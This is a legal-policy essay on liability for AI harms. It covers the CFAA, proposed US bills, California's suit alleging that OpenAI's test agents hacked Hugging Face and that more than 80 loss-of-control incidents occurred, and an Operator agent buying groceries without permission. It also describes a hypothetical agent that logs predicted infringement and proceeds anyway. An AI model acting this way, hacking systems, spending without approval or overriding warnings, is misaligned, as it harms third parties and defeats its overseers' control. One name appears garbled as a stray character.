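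The developer's standard is a troubling basis for prison. Murphy said executives could go to jail if their products cause damage, yet a person who "should have known" something may simply have been careless, and American criminal law usually requires more than carelessness for a serious offence. Hawley himself spoke of holding companies liable for reckless design, a higher standard than the one 葉 describes. It would be fairer to require recklessness for criminal punishment and leave carelessness to civil claims.

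Bailey doubts that amending the CFAA would help, because laws of this kind are supposed to be neutral about technology. Congress could meet this objection by making it an offence to recklessly release any software that breaks into other people's computers, whether or not an AI model controls it. Prosecutors could not use any new offence against OpenAI for the July breach, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment.

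Hawley's office announced the bill on 1 October in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the senators had introduced it. Like the AI LEAD Act, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### The case for existing law

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, shares Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's preference for existing liability law over new rules, according to Stanciuc. The administration's reasoning is partly economic, as Trump and many Republicans fear that regulation would slow American companies in their competition with China.

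On 29 September, AI executives signed a White House statement that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely, and Trump called the commitment "morally binding". Ten days later, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delay. Neither step gives an injured company a right to compensation. The signed statement could still have some legal effect, since a company that publicly promises to control its systems but fails to may face a claim for deceiving the public.

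Ohm partly supports the administration's position. He told the senators that the Federal Trade Commission could use its power over unfair and deceptive practices, and that victims could sue under state tort law, which judges have adapted to new situations for centuries. He sees a place for criminal law too, but thinks the need to prove intent, a standard written for people, limits its use. He also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, as some rival bills would, so he evidently does not think existing law is enough.

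Gabriel Weil's more pessimistic warning, that an agent could do something criminal and leave nobody liable, is most convincing for criminal law. If Hugging Face sued for negligence, it would have to show that OpenAI's carelessness caused a loss for which the law allows compensation, but not that anyone at OpenAI knew of the intrusion. Proving such a loss could be a serious obstacle, because American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses caused by carelessness, and the victim of a hack may have lost mainly staff time and the cost of an investigation.

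Existing law also works only after somebody has discovered the harm. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would require large developers to keep the ability to limit, suspend or shut down powerful systems, and to report certain serious incidents to the government. OpenAI was already able to shut down its test in July but lacked a timely warning that it needed to, so monitoring and reporting incidents may matter more than the shutdown requirement.

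### California's claims against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and plays down the idea of rogue AI (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The state alleges that OpenAI decided to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. This account attributes the harm to people's decisions, much as California's law against the autonomy defence requires defendants to do.

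The first claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI's testing was unsafe and that the company misled the public about its safeguards. The statute generally does not require intent, so California can avoid the problem that prosecutors would have with the CFAA. The complaint still alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed advanced models without adequate monitoring.

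The second claim is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Knowledge may matter more here. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing that it was hazardous, although they did not know which children it would poison. If a court applied the same reasoning to OpenAI, the state could rely on the company's knowledge that its agents were dangerous, without proving that the company knew about the intrusion at Hugging Face. But lead paint was in a great many homes, and OpenAI can argue that a few days of hacking one company did not interfere with a right of the public at large. The state answers that anything relying on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk next time.

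Two of the allegations bear closely on control and knowledge. California alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards in the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them while it trains and experiments with models (Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27. If the figure is right and enough of the incidents came before July, OpenAI would find it very hard to plead ignorance of the general danger. As in *Garcia*, though, relying on knowledge could favor a company that kept no count, since it would have no such figure to give investigators. The state partly addresses this problem by challenging the lack of monitoring itself.

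OpenAI told CNBC that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to its technical report, an independent report it had commissioned, and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. These steps help OpenAI when a court considers what it should now have to do, but they help less against the claim about July. The danger was arguably more foreseeable because other laboratories had the same problem.

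| | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | AI Agent Accountability Act | California's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could have prevented the harm, and how? | OpenAI, by monitoring or stopping the test, but this does not prove the offence. | Developers, through safeguards. Operators, by not running an agent they know to be dangerous. | OpenAI, through its test environment, safeguards and monitoring. |
| Who knew, or should have known? | On OpenAI's account, nobody there knew of the intrusion in time. | Developers who should have known that the agent could hack. Operators who knew of the danger. | OpenAI allegedly knew that its models were dangerous and its environment flawed. |
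| At what moment? | During the unauthorised access. | Presumably when the developer chose its safeguards and the operator ran the agent. | Before and during the tests, and when OpenAI described its safety practices. |
| What turns on the answer? | Criminal guilt, and civil liability to the victim. | Criminal and civil liability for an agent's hacking. | Court orders, penalties and repayment. |

The allegations are unproven. Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. The office complains that the company answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. Only OpenAI has the internal records that would show who noticed the agents' behaviour in May and June, so how much the state can prove OpenAI knew may depend on whether it can obtain them.

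The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, a small amount for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be much higher if the court counted misleading statements separately, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. An order to change how OpenAI tests its agents would probably matter more. The court could set conditions for the sandbox and monitoring before the next test, while the company still controlled what its agents could reach.

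## What the cases share, where they differ and what each test rewards

OpenAI had almost all the control in the Hugging Face breach, so the remaining dispute is mostly about what its staff knew. In other cases the company plainly knew of the problem, and the court decided on other grounds. The table compares the main rulings, laws and incidents. The entries on *Garcia* and the Hugging Face breach rest partly on allegations, and the Munich rulings are not final.

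| | Who could have prevented the harm, and how? | Who knew, or should have known? | At what moment? | What turned on the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coyote System* | Coyote, by changing its sorting rules. | Awareness was unnecessary. | When engineers wrote the rules. | The hosting exemption. |
| *GEMA v OpenAI* | OpenAI, through training data and filters. | Knowledge of a particular infringement was unnecessary. | During training and with each answer. | Damages and an order to stop. |
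| Google's AI Overviews | Google, by checking summaries against their sources. | Google, from two complaints. | After the complaints. | An order to stop. |
| *Cox v. Sony* | Cox, by disconnecting accounts. | Cox knew which accounts, but that was not enough. | While it served them. | Contributory liability. |
| *Garcia* | Google, by withholding technology and chips. | Google, allegedly, from its own research. | While it assisted the app's maker. | Whether the claim could proceed. |
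| *Getty Images* (watermarks) | Stability, by filtering training images. | Knowledge was unnecessary. | At training and release. | Trade mark infringement. |
| Hangzhou platform | The platform, by removing LoRAs. | The platform should have known from its own pages. | While it displayed them. | Liability for helping users. |
| Guangzhou website | The website, by filtering prompts. | The website should have foreseen infringement. | While it answered prompts. | Damages. |
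| AI Act, general-purpose models | The developer, or a fine-tuner that used enough compute. | Knowledge is irrelevant. | When someone modifies the model. | Who owes the provider's duties. |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, through design and updates. | Awareness is irrelevant, though an undiscoverable defect is a defence. | At sale, or later while control lasts. | Compensation. |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, through design and warnings. | This matters for carelessness and warnings only. | For warnings, when the product leaves the developer's control. | Damages, unless the developer cannot pay. |
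| OpenClaw incident | The deployer, by reviewing posts. | The deployer should have foreseen trouble and later knew of it. | Before publication and for six days after. | Possible liability, still undecided. |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Perplexity, by excluding Amazon's store. | Perplexity knew of Amazon's refusal, which did not decide the appeal. | When the assistant used the store. | The injunction. |
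| Hugging Face breach | OpenAI, by monitoring or stopping its tests. | OpenAI knew of the general danger but, on its account, not of the intrusion. | Before and during the tests. | Criminal guilt and California's civil claims. |

In every row, somebody could have prevented the harm. The usual problem in these cases was that several parties each had a different kind of control, whereas people often worry that an autonomous system will leave nobody in control.

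Knowledge mattered less than its place in internet law suggests. In half of the rows, it was either unnecessary or not enough. It mattered most where a claimant accused one company of helping someone else do wrong, as in *Garcia* and the Hangzhou case. Since *Cox*, knowledge alone is not enough for such claims in American copyright law.

### Four kinds of control

Judges and legislators use the word "control" for at least four powers:

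- Control over training is the power to choose a model's data and test the result before release. It ends with the training, but its effects remain in every copy. The London and Munich courts relied on it against Stability and OpenAI.
- Control over modification is the power to change a finished model. A fine-tuner has it, as does anyone who downloads open weights. The EU's rules on substantial modification depend on it.
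- Control over distribution is the power to decide what reaches other people. A repository has it over model files, and Coyote had it over drivers' reports.
- Control over live operation is the power to watch a system at work, filter its answers, limit its tools or switch it off. Cox had a crude form of it, and the person who ran the OpenClaw agent had nearly all of it.

A party can have one of these powers and lack the rest. A court that finds the developer "controlled" the clinic's booking agent may be right about the agent's training but wrong about its operation on the evening the patient wrote. It is more useful to ask whether a company could have prevented the particular harm with the power it had. If the booking conversations caused the fault, the software firm could have prevented the harm through its power over modification, and the clinic could have done so through its power over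 live operation.

Courts also have to decide how much of a power is enough. Matheson's *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms* reads *Coyote System* narrowly, so that a platform may still recommend, categorise and index material and loses the exemption only if its algorithm does more. The firm notes that the judges cited *YouTube and Cyando* without indicating that they were overruling it. This reading is plausible, but the boundary is hard to draw because a recommender system also determines the order in which people see material.

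### Why a company might prefer not to look

Suppose people misuse a hosted model 100 times in a month. The company that runs it monitors the service, finds all 100 misuses and stops 60. People misuse a competitor's model just as often, but the competitor doesn't monitor for misuse. If the law makes a company liable only for misuses that it knows about and fails to stop, the first company could be liable for 40 and the competitor for none, even though the competitor's service did two and a half times as much harm.

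Model developers are more likely than website hosts to know about a harm they cannot stop. A host that finds an unlawful video can delete it, but a developer that finds a dangerous tendency in a model may have no reliable way to remove it. Feng's *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs Drawing Experience on Internet Intermediary* describes machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular material from a trained model, as still at an early stage.

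Other rules give different results. The figures below are based on the assumptions that a careful company would have found and stopped the same misuses the first company did, and that every victim can prove which model was involved.

| What creates liability | Misuses for which the monitoring company is liable | Misuses for which the competitor is liable |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to help the misuse | 0 | 0 |
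| Actual knowledge | 40 | 0 |
| Constructive knowledge, with no allowance for misuses that nobody could stop | 40 | 100 |
| Negligence | 0 | 60 |
| Strict liability | 40 | 100 |

A constructive knowledge test removes the competitor's advantage. Negligence also protects the first company, because it took reasonable care. The Hangzhou court's rule is similar because it requires a platform that should have known of infringement to take the necessary measures. Strict liability gives the first company a reason to keep looking for ways to stop the other 40.

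Even under strict liability, a company can benefit from not knowing about a danger. Ramakrishnan points out that American juries can award punitive damages, and tend to award more for pain and suffering, when they see evidence that a company knew of a danger. The company's own research may also help a victim prove that the product caused the injury. Drug and car makers have the same incentive to avoid research, but regulators require them to test and report. He finds no comparable regime for AI development.

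Under constructive knowledge and negligence tests, a court must still work out what monitoring would have revealed. Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability, argues that victims will often fail at this step. A victim who shows that a developer skipped a safety test must also show that the test would have prevented the injury, which is hard because models are opaque. Ramakrishnan answers that American courts often relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), an appeals court reasoned that if an act is careless because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may find that the carelessness caused it. On that reasoning, a patient injured by an untested medical agent would not need to show in detail what the missing test would have revealed.

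Wilful-blindness rules fill less of the gap, because they apply only when a company deliberately avoids confirming a suspicion. If the competitor's engineers had reported signs of widespread misuse, and its managers had then cancelled a monitoring project to avoid learning more, a court could treat the company as if it knew about the misuse. If nobody there had ever thought about misuse, the rules would not apply. They therefore apply more easily to a calculating company than to an indifferent one, and they achieve little under a rule like the one in *Cox*.

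Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could directly penalise the failure to look. A developer that injured someone would pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired independent experts to investigate risks of that kind. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for not having hired such experts. These penalties would make the competitor's policy expensive. However, they apply only once a victim has won a case, so a company can still ignore the penalties if it expects that its victims will never trace their injuries to it.

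### What Article 7 protects

Under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, intermediaries do not lose their liability exemptions "solely because" they search for illegal content voluntarily, in good faith and diligently (*EU Digital Law. Art 7 DSA Voluntary own-initiative investigations and legal compliance*, 2025).

The legislators did not want to discourage voluntary checks, so under recital 26 (Council of the European Union, 2022) courts should disregard them when deciding whether a provider is neutral. In the recitals, diligence includes respecting users' rights and making reasonable efforts to minimise errors by automated tools. A provider that meets these conditions can still lose the exemption for other reasons.

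One such reason is what the provider finds. Recital 22 lists a provider's own investigations among the ways it can gain actual knowledge, after which it must act quickly. If the monitoring company in the example were a host, Article 7 would stop it from losing its neutral status for investigating, but it could still be liable because it knew about the 40 misuses it had failed to stop. This protection is good enough for a website that can delete whatever it discovers, but much less useful to a company that can only reduce how often a model misbehaves.

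Article 7 also covers only intermediaries and illegal content, so it would rarely help a developer whose model gives bad medical advice. Feng wants a similar protection for companies that offer generative AI, so that courts would not presume a company knew of an infringement merely because it ran filters or checks. This would help a company whose filters had missed something, but not one whose employee had read a report on the problem and found no way to fix it. In that case, courts would have to decide whether the company responded reasonably to what it learned, as they do in negligence cases.

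### Whether giving up control pays

A control test can create a similar incentive if it counts only what a company could do at the moment of harm. A developer could then reduce its liability by publishing its model's weights and leaving customers to run the model without monitoring.

The difficulty of proof adds to the reward. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a criminal who uses a model in a cyberattack. If the developer hosts the model, the developer's logs can provide proof that the attacker used it. If the attacker ran a downloaded copy, the victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. Suppose only 30 of the 100 victims of an open model could trace their losses to it. Under strict liability, its developer would pay for 30, while the hosting company that had stopped 60 misuses would pay for the other 40.

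Ramakrishnan thinks negligence handles this better, because a jury is more likely to find a developer careless if it chose the riskier form of release without a good reason. Strict liability does not discourage that choice in this way. He is right about the incentive, but a victim who cannot identify the model loses under either rule.

Courts can reduce the reward by treating publication as an exercise of control, since a developer still has its other powers when it decides to give them up. The London judge came close to this when she held Stability responsible for watermarks that its training choices had caused on other people's computers. The Product Liability Directive has a more mixed effect, because a developer that can still update its model is also liable for some defects that appear later. That longer liability is reasonable if courts expect more testing from a company that will soon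 be unable to repair its model.

The opposite worry is that a control test will penalize companies for keeping safeguards. This could happen under the hosting exemption, because a provider either has the exemption for a piece of information or does not, and a safety filter looks somewhat like control under *Coyote System*. Recital 26 should protect the filter, but the Court in that case was interpreting the 2000 directive, which has no equivalent of Article 7, and it has not yet said how its ruling fits with that article.

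In a negligence case, the same filter usually helps the company. Feng adds that filters can reduce liability by showing that a product was not designed to facilitate infringement. Under this approach, a company that can filter has a duty to do so sensibly, but is not automatically liable for everything that gets through.

Control can also be a poor guide to who was careless. Under an older version of an American rule, a jury may infer carelessness from an accident if the thing that caused it was under the defendant's "exclusive control". That version would defeat the claim of the clinic's patient, because three parties shared control of the agent. Under the version Ramakrishnan prefers, a jury may infer carelessness if accidents of this type ordinarily result from carelessness by a class of companies that includes the defendant.

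### Dividing a loss of 90,000 euros

Suppose a court values the patient's loss at 90,000 euros. It divides that sum by fault, assigning 30,000 to the developer, 45,000 to the fine-tuner and 15,000 to the clinic as deployer. The fine-tuner is insolvent and pays nothing.

If each party owes only its own share, the patient receives 45,000 euros and bears the other half of the loss herself. Under joint and several liability, she can collect all 90,000 from either the developer or the clinic. Those two must then settle who bears the fine-tuner's unpaid 45,000, which the law could allocate in several ways.

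| Rule | Patient receives | Developer finally pays | Clinic finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate shares | €45,000 | €30,000 | €15,000 |
| Joint and several, with the missing share divided by fault | €90,000 | €60,000 | €30,000 |
| Joint and several, with the missing share left on the developer | €90,000 | €75,000 | €15,000 |
| Joint and several, with the missing share left on the clinic | €90,000 | €30,000 | €60,000 |

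In the last row the clinic pays four times its share, perhaps only because the patient sued it first. Dividing the missing amount in proportion to fault seems fairer, since the order of lawsuits has nothing to do with blame. The developer was twice as much at fault as the clinic, so it would pay 30,000 of the missing 45,000 and the clinic would pay 15,000. The AI LEAD Act's wording leaves unclear whether the patient would receive 90,000 or 45,000.

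The choice also affects how companies behave before any harm occurs. With separate shares, a developer loses nothing if it leaves the risky work to a customer with no assets. With joint and several liability, it has a reason to check that the customer is competent and insured. This works well for a developer that selects its business partners but badly for one that publishes its weights, because it cannot vet everyone who downloads them.

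Insolvency also weakens the insolvent company's own incentives to take care. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than a trillion dollars choosing between two ways to release a model. One carries a 1 per cent risk of a trillion dollars of damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1 per cent risk of five trillion. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to prefer the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care. A software firm with 10,000 euros in the bank is in a similar position if it faces liability for a patient's heart attack.

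In the United States, the patient's own conduct could reduce her award further. The defendants would surely point out that she accepted an appointment three weeks away when she could have called an ambulance. Suppose a jury found her 10 per cent at fault for a loss of $90,000. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, counts 45 states that would reduce her damages proportionally, to $81,000. She would recover nothing in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia or the District of Columbia. If the jury found her exactly 50 per cent at fault, ten more states would bar her claim.

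Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, fears that developers will use these rules to blame the people who use agents. He cites a reporter who had logged OpenAI's Operator agent into his grocery account. The agent spent $31.43 on eggs without his permission, although OpenAI had built safeguards against unapproved purchases. A court would have to decide how much the reporter was at fault for giving the agent access.

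### Three schemes for the supply chain

Splitting the loss was easy in the example because the shares were given. Researchers have proposed several ways to determine the shares, or at least to decide who should owe a duty.

Feng proposes grading duties under German copyright and personality rights law, which protects interests such as reputation, by a company's place in the supply chain. Developers that supply models to businesses or publish them as open source would have no duty to investigate particular infringements or filter outputs, even after a victim notified them. Companies that build products on those models would have to act on notices. A developer that also offered a public chat service would have the same duty for that service, and would have to heed infringement reports from trusted organisations. An especially risky service might have to look for infringements without waiting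 for a notice. Feng gives the Hangzhou platform as an example.

A court could apply this scheme fairly easily, because nobody has to examine the model's internal workings. The court needs to know who offered the product, for what purpose, and what complaints arrived. Contracts, websites and complaint records usually show this, and model documentation can help show the intended purpose.

The exemption for developers is the weak point. The developer may be the only one who can properly repair a fault in the base model, but it would have no duty to try, however many notices it received. Feng argues that business customers can foresee problems because they know how they will use a model, and that contracts can spread the risk. Microsoft and Google, for example, promise to cover some customers' copyright losses if the customers follow certain rules. But someone who downloads open weights for free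 usually has no such contract.

An exemption like this would also cost the patient money if a legislature extended it to injuries. With the developer out of the case, a court might split the 90,000 euros between the fine-tuner and the clinic in the same proportion as before. The clinic's share would rise to 22,500 euros, and under separate shares the patient would receive only that amount.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes drawing a graph of what happened. People, companies and AI agents appear as points, and arrows between them represent instructions, design choices and other influences. A court would give each arrow a heavy, moderate or light weight based on whether the action gave the system a harmful goal, whether the harm was foreseeable given what the system could predict, and whether the action fell short of reasonable safety design. The AI agent can never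 be liable, so the blame passes back through it to people and companies.

For the booking agent, the software firm's arrow would probably carry a large weight if every training conversation had ended in an appointment. The weight of the clinic's arrow would depend on how a court viewed the instruction to keep the calendar full. The graph would prevent the parties from giving separate accounts of the same accident, and it would show which arrows had no supporting evidence.

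Mukherjee and Chang's graph requires far more evidence than Feng's scheme, including reward functions, design documents, safety tests and records of code changes. Logs and public documentation supply only part of this, and the rest must come from the companies' files. Gathering it could cost too much for a claim of 90,000 euros. The graph also doesn't produce each party's share. Mukherjee and Chang leave the weights to the judge or jury, and two competent experts could draw the same arrows but weigh them differently. A weight such as "heavy" also doesn't translate into a specific sum such as 45,000 euros.

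Economists offer a simpler principle, that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, but it can support nearly opposite results. Haykel applies it to AI agents and concludes that liability should lean towards developers, because they control the design, training data and safety measures, while users generally lack expertise and control. Feng notes that lawyers often describe website hosts as able to prevent harm at the lowest cost, and puts most duties on the companies nearest to the user.

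The answer depends on costs and on the number of clinics and firms, which neither of them supplies. Suppose each clinic could test its agent and send symptoms to a nurse for 200 euros, the software firm could add emergency conversations to its training data for 20,000, and the developer could correct the base model for 500,000. Assume that each precaution works equally well. If the firm serves 50 clinics, the clinics can solve the problem most cheaply, for 10,000 euros in total. If it serves 1,000, the clinics would spend 200,000, so the firm can solve it most cheaply. If thirty such firms have built on the same faulty model, their separate repairs would cost 600,000, so it is cheapest for the developer to correct the model.

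Logs can help count incidents, and documentation may show which precautions a company took, but neither normally records what an untried precaution would have cost or how well it would have worked. Haykel wants developers to disclose more about their safety methods, partly so that courts can compare them. He also suggests that legislatures could presume a developer liable if its agent departed from published reliability methods or best practice, unless the developer showed that it had complied. The victim would then have less technical evidence to provide, but the presumption requires agreed standards, which he says the industry lacks.

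### Proving knowledge and control

Control is usually easier to prove than knowledge. Contracts, account permissions and software settings show who could have changed an agent's instructions or switched it off. Version histories record who altered a model and when, and an agent's logs record which tools it used and whether a person had to approve each step. In the clinic's case, those records would show within a day or two that the agent had no way to contact a nurse.

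To prove actual knowledge, a claimant must show that a person received the information and understood it. A log can show that the system raised an alert, and perhaps that an employee opened it. The claimant needs emails, incident reports and testimony to prove the rest. The patient has the agent's messages to her, which prove what it told her but not who had seen it make the same mistake before.

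Mukherjee and Chang would also use the system's own warnings as evidence. They imagine an agent that logs a high probability of copyright infringement, then logs that it is proceeding because its objective has priority. In their view, a developer whose system predicted the harm cannot call it unforeseeable. Feng would count only human knowledge that a particular output is illegal, because a model does not make legal judgments as a person does. The two views are compatible if courts treat an unread warning as evidence of constructive knowledge. Even then, a company has a fair excuse for missing a real warning if its filter raises ten thousand false alarms a day, but it has no such excuse for designing its agent to carry on after a clear warning.

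Model documentation is better evidence of what a customer knew than of what the developer knew. If the developer's documentation had warned against medical use, the software firm could hardly claim it was unaware of the risk. If the documentation didn't mention symptoms, the developer might have been unaware of the fault, or might have known and left it out. Internal test reports would show which, but a claimant can normally get them only through a court.

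A court cannot order a company to hand over records that it never made. The Product Liability Directive's presumption against a manufacturer that refuses to disclose evidence therefore doesn't address a company that never checks how its system behaves. Mukherjee and Chang partly address this by treating a failure to run adversarial tests as strong evidence of carelessness. Courts could treat missing logs the same way where a business could easily have kept them, though they should expect less of a hobbyist running an agent at home.

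Claimants may also struggle to find someone to explain the records. Ramakrishnan observes that former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the independent organisations that test models. Some of these founders may still own shares in those companies, and their organisations depend on the companies for access to new models. Academics also have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry. He gives these difficulties as one reason to let a victim reach a jury by showing an obvious malfunction.
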